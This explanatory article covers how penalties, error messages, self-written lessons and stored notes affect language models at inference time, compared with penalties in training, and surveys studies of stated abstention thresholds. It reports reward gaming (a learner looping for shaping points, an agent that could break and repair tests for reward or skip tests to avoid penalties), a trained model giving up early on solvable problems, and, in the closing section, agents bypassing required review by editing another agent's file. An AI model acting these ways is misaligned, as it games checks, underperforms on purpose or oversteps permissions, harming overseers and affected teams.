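# Penalties, failure feedback and self-written lessons given to language models at inference time

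## How text can change a model whose weights stay fixed

Penalties, failure feedback and self-written lessons are text that people and programs give a language model to make some outcome less likely. A prompt may include a warning that wrong answers lose points. A coding tool may return an error message. After a failed attempt, a model may write advice for itself, which software may store and show to the model again a week later. The model receives this text at inference time, when it is in use after training, and the text doesn't retrain it.

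A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the function again, until the output is complete. Training sets the function's many adjustable values, called weights, in some methods by rewarding good outputs. The weights then stay fixed, but different input text can still change the probabilities and therefore the output.

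When the weights are fixed, only the input can vary. Engineers call this input the context. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, defines it as the set of tokens included when sampling from a model. The context includes the user's question, the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the contents of files and a record of earlier steps. The model has no points to lose, and a sentence such as "a wrong answer costs ten points" affects it only as part of this input, whether or not anyone deducts points.

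### Log-probabilities and nats

Suppose that a coding agent has to repair a small Python program. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, acting through tools and reading the results. The program should return the median of a list of numbers:

```python
def median(values):
    s = sorted(values)
    n = len(s)
    return s[n // 2]
```

It works for lists of odd length. For the list [1, 3] it returns 3, and the test expects 2, the average of the two middle items. So the agent needs a separate line for lists of even length, and it might write this one:

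`return (s[n // 2] + s[n // 2 + 1]) / 2`

The line is off by one. Python counts from zero, so the two middle items are at positions n // 2 − 1 and n // 2. On [1, 3], the line reaches past the end of the list.

How likely is the model to write exactly this line? Since it produces one token at a time, the probability of the line is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the context and the tokens already written. Such products become tiny very quickly, so researchers add logarithms instead. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, a study of agents that repeat failed actions, writes the log-probability of an action *a* in a context *C* as

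log π(a | C) = log π(a₁ | C) + log π(a₂ | C, a₁) + log π(a₃ | C, a₁, a₂) + …

where π stands for the model's probabilities and a₁, a₂, a₃ are the tokens of the action. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A certain output has a log-probability of zero, and every other output has a negative one.

Small changes in each token's probability add up over a whole line. If the faulty line has 20 tokens and each has a probability of 0.9, the line's log-probability is about −2.1 nats, so the model has a 12% chance of writing the whole line. If a change in the context raises every token's probability to 0.99, the line's log-probability rises to −0.2 nats and the chance to 82%.

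A rise of one nat in an output's log-probability multiplies its probability by about 2.7. For a rare output, the odds grow by almost the same factor. If the probability rises from 0.1% to 0.27%, for example, the odds go from 1:999 to roughly 1:367. The odds of a common output grow by more, since a rise of one nat takes a probability from 30% to 82% and multiplies the odds by ten. An output that starts at one in a million can gain several nats and still almost never appear. A long action has more tokens over which to gain or lose nats, so it makes sense to compare a one-line command with a whole program only after dividing by length.

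### In-context learning

In-context learning is a model's adaptation to the text in its input. The usual description comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which presented GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. The paper describes training as an outer loop, in which a model acquires a broad set of skills. In-context learning is the inner loop, in which the model uses those skills to adapt to the task specified by the text as it processes a single sequence. The text could be an instruction alone, an instruction with one worked example, or as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. The weights stayed fixed in all of these cases.

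Brown and colleagues deliberately kept their terms neutral on whether a model learns a new task at inference time or recognises a pattern from training. The difference matters for negative signals. "The date library changed its argument order last week" gives the model information that training could not have supplied, whereas "Check your list positions" can at best trigger a habit the model already has.

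Most of the theory that followed dealt with worked examples, which are pairs of inputs and correct outputs. Penalties and error messages don't have this form. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue for a definition wide enough to include both. They define in-context learning as any case where earlier text improves later predictions by a non-trivial amount, and they count instructions, explanations and role descriptions among the texts that can do this. Their test is whether the best possible policy with access to the whole history does better than the best possible policy with only the present observation and the time step. The repair job passes this test because an agent that can see its failed line and the error could avoid repeating the line, while an agent with only the original file would have no reason to avoid it.

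That shows only what an ideal reader could extract. A text can change a model's behaviour without improving it, or make it worse, and the definition does not guarantee that a given model will benefit from an error message.

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that for a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, computing with a context is mathematically equivalent to computing without it after a small update to some of the weights. This equivalence applies to a single computation. The stored weights do not change, and the text stops having an effect once it is removed from the context.

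### One turn of the agent loop

A language model on its own answers one prompt and stops. It has no memory between calls, and it can request a tool but cannot run one, as Hugging Face explains in *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*. A harness is the program that supplies these missing functions. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, sets four conditions: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools that act on an outside environment; management of what enters and leaves the context; and at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that works whether or not the model follows instructions. "Harness" can also mean software that scores a model on a benchmark. De Macedo distinguishes the two by timing: an agent harness acts while the task is running, and an evaluation harness measures the result afterwards.

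Context management matters most for negative signals. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists several choices that go into designing a harness, including what the model sees, how observations come back to it and how the system recovers from failures. Most designs for a negative signal are choices of this kind.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes one turn of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and the median repair follows the same steps. The harness first sends the model a context containing the developer's instructions, the tool definitions, a description of the agent's permissions, the working directory and finally the user's request to make the failing test pass. The model outputs a tool call that inserts the faulty line and runs the tests. The harness executes the call, and the Python interpreter stops with `IndexError: list index out of range`. The harness then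 appends the call and the error to the context and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user with no further tool call.

In Gumaan's notation, one pass through the loop is

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

where Cₜ is the context at step t, aₜ the action, oₜ the observation that came back, and ⊕ means appending. The growing record of actions and observations is the transcript. Almost every agent framework applies this formula literally, according to Gumaan: the harness copies the action into the transcript word for word. After the failed test run, then, the next context contains the faulty line itself as well as the error that it caused.

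Codex uses stateless requests, so it sends the entire conversation each time instead of relying on the server to keep it. With this design, the model has access to an earlier failure only if the harness includes it again. Each old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, which lets the server reuse its earlier computation. If the harness deletes or rewrites a failed action in the middle of the transcript, the server can reuse only the computation before that point and must process the rest again. Bolin reports that when settings change mid-conversation, Codex appends a new message where possible instead of changing earlier ones.

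### Four negative signals in one repair job

The agent that repairs `median` could meet a negative signal at four different moments.

An announced penalty is a loss attached to some outcome and stated before the model acts. For example, a developer can add this sentence to the instructions: "You lose 10 points for each test run that fails after your edit."

Then the agent inserts its faulty line and the test run crashes with an `IndexError`. The line and the error now both appear in the transcript, and together they form a failure record.

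Suppose the agent makes several more bad edits and reaches its step limit. The harness restores the original file and prompts the model to explain what went wrong. The model writes, "I averaged the middle item and the one after it. For even lengths, use the middle item and the one before it, and try a two-item list first." The harness places this text in the context of a second attempt. The text is a lesson, meaning advice that an agent writes for itself after one attempt and reads at the next.

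Finally, a persistent note keeps a lesson available after the task ends. For example, a project file can contain the sentence "Try statistics functions on lists of length 0, 1 and 2 before running the full test suite", and the harness can load that file a month later when another user asks the model to repair a function that computes percentiles.

| Signal | Who writes it | When the model reads it | How long it lasts |
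|---|---|---|---|
| Announced penalty | The developer or the user | Before the first action, and again at every later call | While the instructions stay in the context, usually a whole session |
| Failure record | The model writes the action, a tool or interpreter produces the error, and the harness joins them | At the next call within the same attempt | Until the attempt ends or the harness shortens the transcript |
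| Lesson | The model, when the harness asks for it after an attempt | At the start of the next attempt at the same task | Until the agent solves the task or runs out of attempts |
| Persistent note | A user or the model; the harness stores it | At the start of later tasks or sessions | Until someone edits or deletes it |

The categories can overlap. A lesson that the harness saves to a file becomes a persistent note, and so does an announced penalty that a developer writes into a file of standing instructions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads two kinds of notes at the start of every session. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes them as instruction files that users write and an "auto memory" that the model writes from the corrections it receives. The same guide advises users to add an instruction when the model makes the same mistake a second time, so a repeated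 failure becomes a note written by the user.

A failure record and a lesson from the same crash can give the model very different text. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) describe this difference in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* using a rendering function, a rule that turns each past attempt and its score into a segment of the context. One rule copies the attempt in full. Another has the model condense the attempt into advice, which may omit the faulty line.

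The signals also differ in reliability. The `IndexError` comes from running the code, so it is reliable evidence of the crash, though it doesn't show the correct position. The lesson contains the model's own diagnosis, which may be mistaken. The note may have been right when someone wrote it but may now be outdated. The announced penalty is a claim about the future, which can be false if no part of the system keeps a score.

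The harness determines how long a signal lasts. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for one call, and a long job can fill it. Harnesses respond with compaction, which replaces the conversation with a shorter version. Anthropic says that in Claude Code the model writes a summary that keeps unresolved bugs and drops redundant tool output. A lighter method only clears old tool calls and their results. Either method can remove the failed line of code, the error message or both, and after a summary the model may be working from a paraphrase of its failure. Text that stays may also have less effect over time, since Anthropic reports that models recall information less accurately as the context grows.

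The four signals only shift probabilities, so an action they make less likely can still occur. Anthropic accordingly calls its notes context and "not enforced configuration", and refers users who need to block an action to a hook, which is ordinary code that runs before a tool call and can stop it. Repetition penalties and edits to internal activations differ from these signals because they change the computation and leave the text as it was. Despite the name, a repetition penalty is an adjustment made by the sampling software, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared after the model has computed those scores. Activation edits alter the intermediate values inside the model while it computes.

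## A penalty in the prompt compared with a penalty in training

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which software scores a model's outputs and changes the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A penalty in this kind of training is a negative number used to calculate the new weights, while a penalty in a prompt is a sentence that the model reads. Both can deduct 3 points for a wrong answer, for example, but researchers who tried both got very different results with the two.

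### How a training penalty changes the weights

A training step begins with sampling. The model writes several outputs for the same prompt, and a program scores each one, for example by running tests or comparing the answer with a known solution. The training software then computes the gradient of each output's log-probability, which is the direction in which to move the weights to make that output more likely. It multiplies the gradient by the score R and takes a small step of size η:

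new weights = old weights + η · R · ∇ log π(a | C)

A training step makes an output more likely if its score is positive and less likely if its score is negative. Many methods first subtract from each score the average for all the outputs sampled from the same prompt. An output that scores zero then becomes less likely if the others scored higher on average.

In a simplified version of the `median` repair, the model can write only three lines: the faulty one (60%), the correct one (30%) and another wrong one (10%). The model samples the faulty line, the test fails and the line scores −1. If the step acts directly on the three values that the model converts into these probabilities, and η is 1, the faulty line falls to 44%, the correct line rises to 44% and the other wrong line rises to 12%. Most of the lost probability goes to the alternative that was already more likely. If the correct line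 had started at 0.1% and the other wrong line at 39.9%, the correct line would stay at 0.1% and the other wrong line would rise to 60%.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), researchers trained two small models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on maths problems using only penalties for wrong answers. The models improved, often matching or beating those trained with standard methods that also reward correct answers. Their chance of finding at least one right answer rose for every number of attempts up to 256. Rewarding only correct answers raised single-attempt accuracy but made the outputs less varied, so the models did worse when they had many attempts. A gradient analysis showed that penalties moved probability from wrong answers to other answers the model was already fairly likely to give. A training penalty therefore works best when the model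 already produces the right answer some of the time.

### Reward shaping

On a long task, a score for the final result gives a learner little guidance, so designers often add smaller rewards and penalties along the way. This practice, called reward shaping, can change which behaviour earns the most reward.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides, gives an example with a bicycle on a line of four positions. Each move between positions loses 1 point, and the last move, from the fourth position to the goal, earns 100. Riding straight to the goal therefore earns 97. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move between positions in the right direction. A forward move now earns 2 points and a backward move still loses 1, so going forward and back again gains 1 point. The best strategy is to do this forever and never reach the goal. Klassen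 also quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learner for cycling towards a goal but didn't penalise it for cycling away. It rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

The repair is to take back the 3 points whenever the bicycle moves backwards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general form of this repair. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s of the task. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

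F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions and no discounting, a forward move gains 3 points and a backward move loses 3. A round trip costs 2 points in total, exactly as it did before the designer added anything.

The best policy (the rule for choosing actions that collects the most reward) stays the same because the extra rewards cancel along any route. Adding them up over a route from s₀ to s_T, with the usual discounting, gives

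F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the states in between cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. If the final state has a potential of zero, just −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Without discounting, any fixed potential for the final state also works.

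Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them all, can make a worse policy come out best in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task. In the undiscounted case, a designer can check a shaping term by confirming that the extra rewards around any closed loop sum to zero (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). A term that passes this check can still change how fast an agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such a term has the same effect on learning as starting the agent with different estimates of how good each action is.

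The same check is useful for a coding agent. If a developer trains the agent with 1 point for every test that goes from failing to passing, it could earn unlimited points by repeatedly breaking and repairing the same test. If the developer instead uses the number of passing tests as the potential, the agent loses a point when it breaks a test and only regains that point when it repairs it. The announced penalty from the earlier example, 10 points for each failed test run, would also be a bad training reward on its own, because an agent could avoid every loss by never running the tests.

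### What differs at inference

| | Penalty in training | Penalty in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| What carries the signal | A number that scales a change to the weights | Tokens in the context |
| Does its size have a fixed unit? | Yes, relative to the other rewards: at +1 and −3, one error cancels three right answers | No. "3 points" has whatever effect those words have on this model |
| How blame reaches an action | The step lowers the probability of the whole badly scored output, and averaging over many samples gradually separates its good parts from its bad ones | The model has to infer from the text which action the penalty concerns |
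| Duration | Every later use of the trained weights | As long as the text stays in the context |
| Reversibility | The developer has to restore older weights or train again | The developer deletes the sentence |
| Can the model read it and reason about it? | Not unless someone also writes it into the prompt | Yes, and it can calculate with it |

The guarantee for potential-based shaping applies only to the middle column, because it assumes a learner that maximises total reward. No process adds up the points mentioned in a prompt, so even a perfectly balanced set of bonuses and penalties in the instructions does not guarantee what the model will do.

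But when the penalty is in the prompt, the model can work out what it implies. For a question with a known scoring rule, the calculation takes one line.

### The break-even rule

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs λ points and abstention ("I don't know") earns 0. If the model's answer is right with probability p, answering earns on average

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

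This is greater than zero, and therefore better than abstaining, only if

p > λ / (1 + λ)

For λ = 3 the threshold is 75%. A model that is right 70% of the time would earn 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2 points per answer, so it should abstain. The threshold rises with the penalty, from 50% at λ = 1 to 83% at λ = 5, 96% at λ = 25 and 99% at λ = 100.

The rule applies to each question separately, and a model that is right 70% of the time overall is rarely 70% likely to be right on every question. If it has a 95% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 45% chance on the other half, it should answer the first half and abstain on the second. It then earns 0.4 points per question, compared with −0.2 for answering everything and 0 for answering nothing. To do this, the model has to tell the two halves apart and then actually abstain on the second.

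### Stated penalties and trained penalties in one study

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested whether models follow this rule when a prompt states the penalty. They used 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 235B and Kimi K2. The questions came from GSM8K (1,319 school maths problems), MedQA (1,273 medical exam questions) and GPQA (448 graduate-level science questions). Each prompt offered "I don't know" as an option. In four of the five conditions, the prompt also gave the scoring rule, with λ set to 1, 5, 25 or 100, and asked for an answer that would maximise the expected reward.

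On GSM8K the models almost never abstained, and their error rates stayed flat as the penalty λ rose from 1 to 100. Answering everything was reasonable at low penalties, because the models got between 85% and 96% of the problems right and so still earned a positive score at λ = 5. At λ = 25 even a model with 96% accuracy scores just below zero if it answers everything, and at λ = 100 it loses about 3 points per problem, whereas abstaining on every problem would score zero.

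On MedQA, no model abstained on any question under any condition, although error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. (Mohamadi and colleagues write that every model's expected reward there was negative from λ = 5 onwards, but that can't be right, because a model with 6% errors would still average 0.64 points at λ = 5.) The multiple-choice format doesn't explain the lack of abstentions, since GPQA used the same format and some models did abstain on it. On GPQA, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% at λ = 100, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. Those were the clearest responses in the study, but they were still far too small, because accuracy on GPQA was between 24% and 74%, and at λ = 100 a model should answer only when it is at least 99% sure.

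A model could fail this test because it overestimates its accuracy or because it answers despite low confidence. The abstention rates don't show which explanation is right, but one transcript is an example of the second. At λ = 5, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that a problem was ambiguous, mentioned the 5-point loss, drafted "I don't know" as the safest response, and then gave a wrong number. The prompt may also have contributed, since it told the models to "provide an answer" and never stated the threshold, so they had to derive it themselves. The next section covers other researchers' tests of stated scoring rules with different wording.

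Mohamadi and colleagues then used the same scoring rule in training, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. At each step, the model answers a batch of problems and may abstain on any of them. A program scores each answer as +1, 0 or −λ, and the training software uses the scores to update the weights. Output the program can't read scores −λ/2.

They first trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B for each penalty λ, using 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie. The copy with λ = 0 almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With λ at 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%. These copies had learned to distinguish easy puzzles from hard ones, abstaining on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. The prompt allowed abstention but didn't mention a penalty, so the difference between the copies came from the training scores.

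Larger penalties made training unstable. At λ = 10, the model's abstention rate on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80, then fell back to 10% by step 300. At λ = 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything. This last result looks like a training failure rather than a sensible response to a high penalty, because the model trained with λ = 10 scored 0.56 points per puzzle when the researchers evaluated it with λ = 20, while abstaining on everything scores 0. The penalties for early errors are probably so large that the model stops answering. All its samples then get the same score, which leaves no differences for the model to learn from.

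For a harder test they trained Qwen3.5-4B, with 4 billion weights, on problems from the two hardest levels of the MATH benchmark. The results are averages over 16 attempts at each of 2,538 problems:

| Training penalty λ | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.25% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.05% | 93.4% |
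| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

Raising the penalty λ from 0 to 1 gives by far the best trade, removing about six wrong answers for every correct answer lost. Raising it to 10 cuts wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model then abstains on 34% of the problems and loses about three correct answers for each error it avoids. That trade still makes sense if an error does ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good. The researchers chose which version of each model to report using the same problems on which they report the results, so the figures may be slightly too favorable.

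The penalty partly taught the model to give up early, and some of the answers it lost were well within its ability. On one logic puzzle, the copy trained without a penalty was right in every attempt, while the λ = 10 copy abstained in 72% of its attempts. Mohamadi and colleagues also read 44 abstentions and found that the model gave time or effort as its reason in 59% of them, as in "This is taking too long", and described a logical dead end in only 14%.

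These results don't compare the two kinds of penalty on equal terms. The prompted models were mostly much larger than the trained ones and answered mostly different questions. There is some overlap on MedQA, where none of the prompted models had abstained. The researchers also trained models on medical questions and report that the effect carried over to MedQA. The prompts for the MATH models also stated the scoring rule, so those models received the penalty both as text and as a training score.

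In a fairer comparison, the researchers trained one Qwen3.5-4B model on MATH with a penalty that varied at random between 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, and wrote the current value into each prompt. If the model had learned to use that number, changing it would have been enough to reproduce all five separately trained models. Its abstention rate did rise with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points, about a quarter of the 34-point rise across the separate models. A model trained at a fixed λ of 3.6, the average of the five values, did slightly better. This is because the average training score of a model that ignores the number depends only on the average penalty. Ignoring the number is therefore an easy solution to find, whereas the benefit of using it has to be learned.

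Developers can get an adjustable penalty in other ways. The study included a model that had learned to report its confidence with each answer, and ordinary code withheld any answer whose confidence was below λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 1 this did almost as well as the model trained for that penalty. At λ = 10 it withheld too many answers and got 42.7% of the problems right, compared with 62.9% for the trained model. Their error rates were nearly the same. A developer can also keep several trained models, query the most cautious one first, and pass the question to the next whenever a model abstains. Going from λ = 10 down to λ = 1 gave 88.5% correct and 6.9% wrong answers, with an average of 1.5 queries per problem. In both designs, code outside the model handles part of the decision, so less depends on how the model interprets a number in its prompt.

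### Is context a temporary weight update?

One objection to this comparison is that text in the context may do the same thing as training, only temporarily. Dherin and colleagues proved that context is equivalent to a small weight update, which seems to support this objection.

Their proof concerns a transformer block, one of the repeated units that make up the model. In each block, an attention layer gathers information from the other tokens, and a small neural network then processes the result, starting by multiplying it by a weight matrix W. Write A(x) for the attention layer's output at token x without the context, and A(C, x) for its output with the context. Then

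W · A(C, x) = (W + ΔW) · A(x), where ΔW = W(A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

The only condition is that A(x) isn't zero. ΔW has rank one, the simplest kind of change to a weight matrix, and is the smallest change that gives the same result. For a full stack of blocks with the shortcut connections that real transformers use, the equivalence also requires changing the biases. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) also derives rank-one updates, but leaves the analysis of models trained on language for future work.

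The same context corresponds to a different weight change at every token, whereas training leaves one set of weights for all of them. As an example with single numbers, suppose W = 2. If the attention output for one token is 1 without the context and 1.5 with it, the required result is 2 × 1.5 = 3, so W has to rise by 1 to produce it without the context. If the output for another token is 2 without the context and 2.2 with it, the required result is 4.4, and W has to rise by only 0.2. Dherin and colleagues also fitted a single fixed change that approximates the effect of a context for all tokens, but they tested it only on a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, a simple kind of curve fitting.

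They also show that the changes, as the context grows token by token, take the form of gradient descent, the same kind of procedure that training uses. But they acknowledge that any sequence of additive changes can be written this way by choosing a suitable loss (the quantity that the procedure reduces). The match with a real learning objective is exact only in a simplified case, with linear attention, worked examples as input and specially chosen weights. In their experiments, a transformer trained on linear regression behaved much the same when given examples in its prompt as it did after ordinary training on them. The examples were pairs of inputs and correct outputs, with no penalties or error messages.

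The equivalence also holds for any text and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network that responds to a penalty with nonsense. So the theorem can't show that a penalty in the context pushes the model in the intended direction. In training, the sign of the score sets the direction, and a small enough step on a penalised output makes that output less likely. The effect of a penalty in a prompt depends on what the model has learned to do with such text. A report that a line of code failed could make the line less likely, have no effect, or make it more likely because the line now appears in the context.

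## Announcing a penalty or a prohibition before the model acts

A developer can try to prevent a mistake by adding a scoring rule, a promised tip, a threat or a prohibition to the prompt. A scoring rule, such as "a wrong answer loses 3 points", gives the model a calculation to carry out. A tip or a threat contains no information about the task. A prohibition that starts with "do not" is the simplest method, but it usually has to name what the developer wants to avoid.

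### Stating a confidence threshold

Many tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that such tests reward unwarranted guessing and so contribute to confident falsehoods. They proposed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that test designers write a confidence threshold t into the prompt, even in established tests such as SWE-bench, which grades software patches.

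With t at 75%, the rule reads "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%. Abstention is scored at 75% correct." A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and abstention 0.75. An answer that is right with probability p earns p points on average, so the model should answer only if p is above 0.75. A penalty of 3 points per wrong answer gives the same threshold, but here the prompt states it, so the model only has to estimate p and compare it with 0.75.

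*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' own test abstained more as t rose. But at t = 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than a model that always abstains.

Moon then tested 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Moon asked them short factual questions from the TriviaQA and PopQA collections. When the prompt told the checkpoints to answer every question, they got between 35% and 61% right, so a 75% threshold should have made them decline many questions.

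With the rule alone, the models declined 20% of questions at t = 0.75. Moon then added one line to the prompt: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." Abstention rose to 91%. The table gives the average abstention rates on 500 questions.

| | No scoring rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

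Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should increase abstention, but it reduced abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it.

With the line, abstention was already 93% at t = 0.5 and had little room to rise, but it didn't rise without the line either, where it had plenty of room. Moon also ran four somewhat larger or different open models. With the line, these abstained on only 38% to 66% of the questions, and raising the threshold added at most 3.4 points.

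Decisions on individual questions were inconsistent too. A model that declines a question at a 50% threshold should also decline it at 90% if its estimate of p stays the same. Without the added line, the checkpoints broke this pattern on 13.5% of questions on average, and the worst did so on 40%.

Other wording changes at t = 0.75 also had large effects. When Moon expressed the rule as point penalties, the checkpoints abstained on 24% of the questions. They abstained on 35% and 10% under two paraphrases of the rule, and on 55% when told only that they could abstain, with no threshold. So the abstention rate depended mainly on how the prompt offered abstention and hardly at all on the threshold's value.

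#### Is the estimate or the comparison at fault?

A model may ignore a threshold because it can't estimate its chance of being right. To test this, Moon showed each checkpoint its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct and the scoring rule, then asked whether to submit the answer or abstain. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), the checkpoints averaged 0.037. They averaged 0.182 when Moon posed the same choice without any question or answer.

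Two of the larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 when Moon supplied the probability. Yet raising the threshold changed their abstention rate on ordinary questions by only about 3 points, so even a model that can compare a given probability with the threshold may not do so for its own answers.

Ordinary code can compare the model's confidence with the threshold t instead. In Moon's version, the model answers every question and then judges in a separate query whether the answer is correct. Software reads the probability the model gives to "correct", adjusts it using questions with known answers, and withholds the answer if the result is below t. The software released answers to 46% of the questions at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, whereas with the "I abstain" line the model answered 7% to 9% at every threshold. The code scored clearly higher at t = 0.5, but the gain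 was small or uncertain at the stricter thresholds.

The adjustment also has to suit the questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the system answered 29% of the questions at t = 0.75 and scored worse than a system that never answers. Applying the threshold in code ensures that raising it won't produce more answers, but the remaining answers can still score worse than not answering.

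Moon also trained OLMo 3 to follow the stated rule, using thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of the questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but adding the line "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to more than 93%. When Moon trained on four thresholds instead of two, the model correctly answered less often as the threshold rose, but adding the same line still made it start answering again.

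### Why studies of stated stakes disagree

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues told ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, that they would lose points for a wrong answer, with penalties ranging from 0.1 to 100 points. Here too, the size of the penalty had almost no effect on how often the models abstained, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that they mostly got wrong. Also telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer changed almost nothing.

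Wang and colleagues also had the models state their confidence, then applied the break-even threshold to it outside the model. On Humanity's Last Exam, this improved every model's score at penalties of 10 or more. For example, GPT-5-mini's penalty-adjusted average rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But all ten averages were still negative, so always abstaining, which scores zero, would have done better. The stated confidence was far too high. Gemini-3-Flash's averaged 89%, with a typical gap of 50 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy.

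Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from 1,118 multiple-choice maths questions, so that abstaining was always right. They measured how often a model picked a wrong option on questions it had answered correctly in every run when the correct option was present. Raising the penalty for a wrong option from 0.5 to 2 points barely changed this rate, which went from 10.2% to 9.9% for Gemini-3.0-Flash. An instruction to abstain if no listed option is valid had a much larger effect, cutting the rate from 31.2% to 9.1% for Gemini and from 23.5% to 12.8% for GPT-5-mini.

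That flat response to the penalty is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that knows no option is right should abstain at any penalty. An unsure model had little reason to change its decision, because the probability of being right that it needed to make answering worthwhile rose only from 11% to 33%, assuming a right answer was worth 4 points throughout.

Other researchers did find that models respond to stated penalties or thresholds. Moon, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that frontier models declined more multiple-choice questions as the penalty grew, though not as many as they should have. Kumaran and colleagues (2026) found that large models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. In a study called I-CALM, Zong and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding abstention had far more effect than penalizing errors.

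Much of the disagreement could come from confusing how strongly a prompt encourages abstention with how much abstention changes as the stakes change. In Kumaran and colleagues' test, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of only 10%, where it should have answered almost any question on which it had a reasonable guess. In Mohamadi and colleagues' test, it abstained on only 20.8% when the penalty called for 99% certainty. The questions and prompts differed between the tests, and those differences evidently affected abstention more than the stakes did. This also fits Moon's reading of I-CALM, that whether a prompt rewards abstention at all may matter much more than the size of the reward.

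Models' decisions also depend on how the task is structured. Wu and colleagues got better decisions when they posed the choice by itself or split the work into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. Moon's checkpoints responded more to the threshold when they were given no question. The scoring rule may have little influence on the final answer when a prompt asks for everything at once.

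Larger models may be better at this, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found that abstention stayed flat in several recent commercial models. Moon's design separates the wording from the threshold and could answer the question for frontier models, but so far Moon has used it only on open models with up to 32 billion parameters.

### A penalty for harmful help between agents

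An agent often has choices besides answering or abstaining, so a penalty may lead it to do the same job more safely. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) tested this with pairs of agents working on a shared code repository.

Each agent has its own task and owns some of the files. One agent, Alice, needs a change in a file that another agent, Bob, owns. The rules require her to ask a reviewer, who is unavailable. Bob has permission to edit his file. Nobody tells him to help, and he gains nothing by helping, but he often makes the change. The researchers call this a favour, and it bypasses the review and can break a service that belongs to an absent third team.

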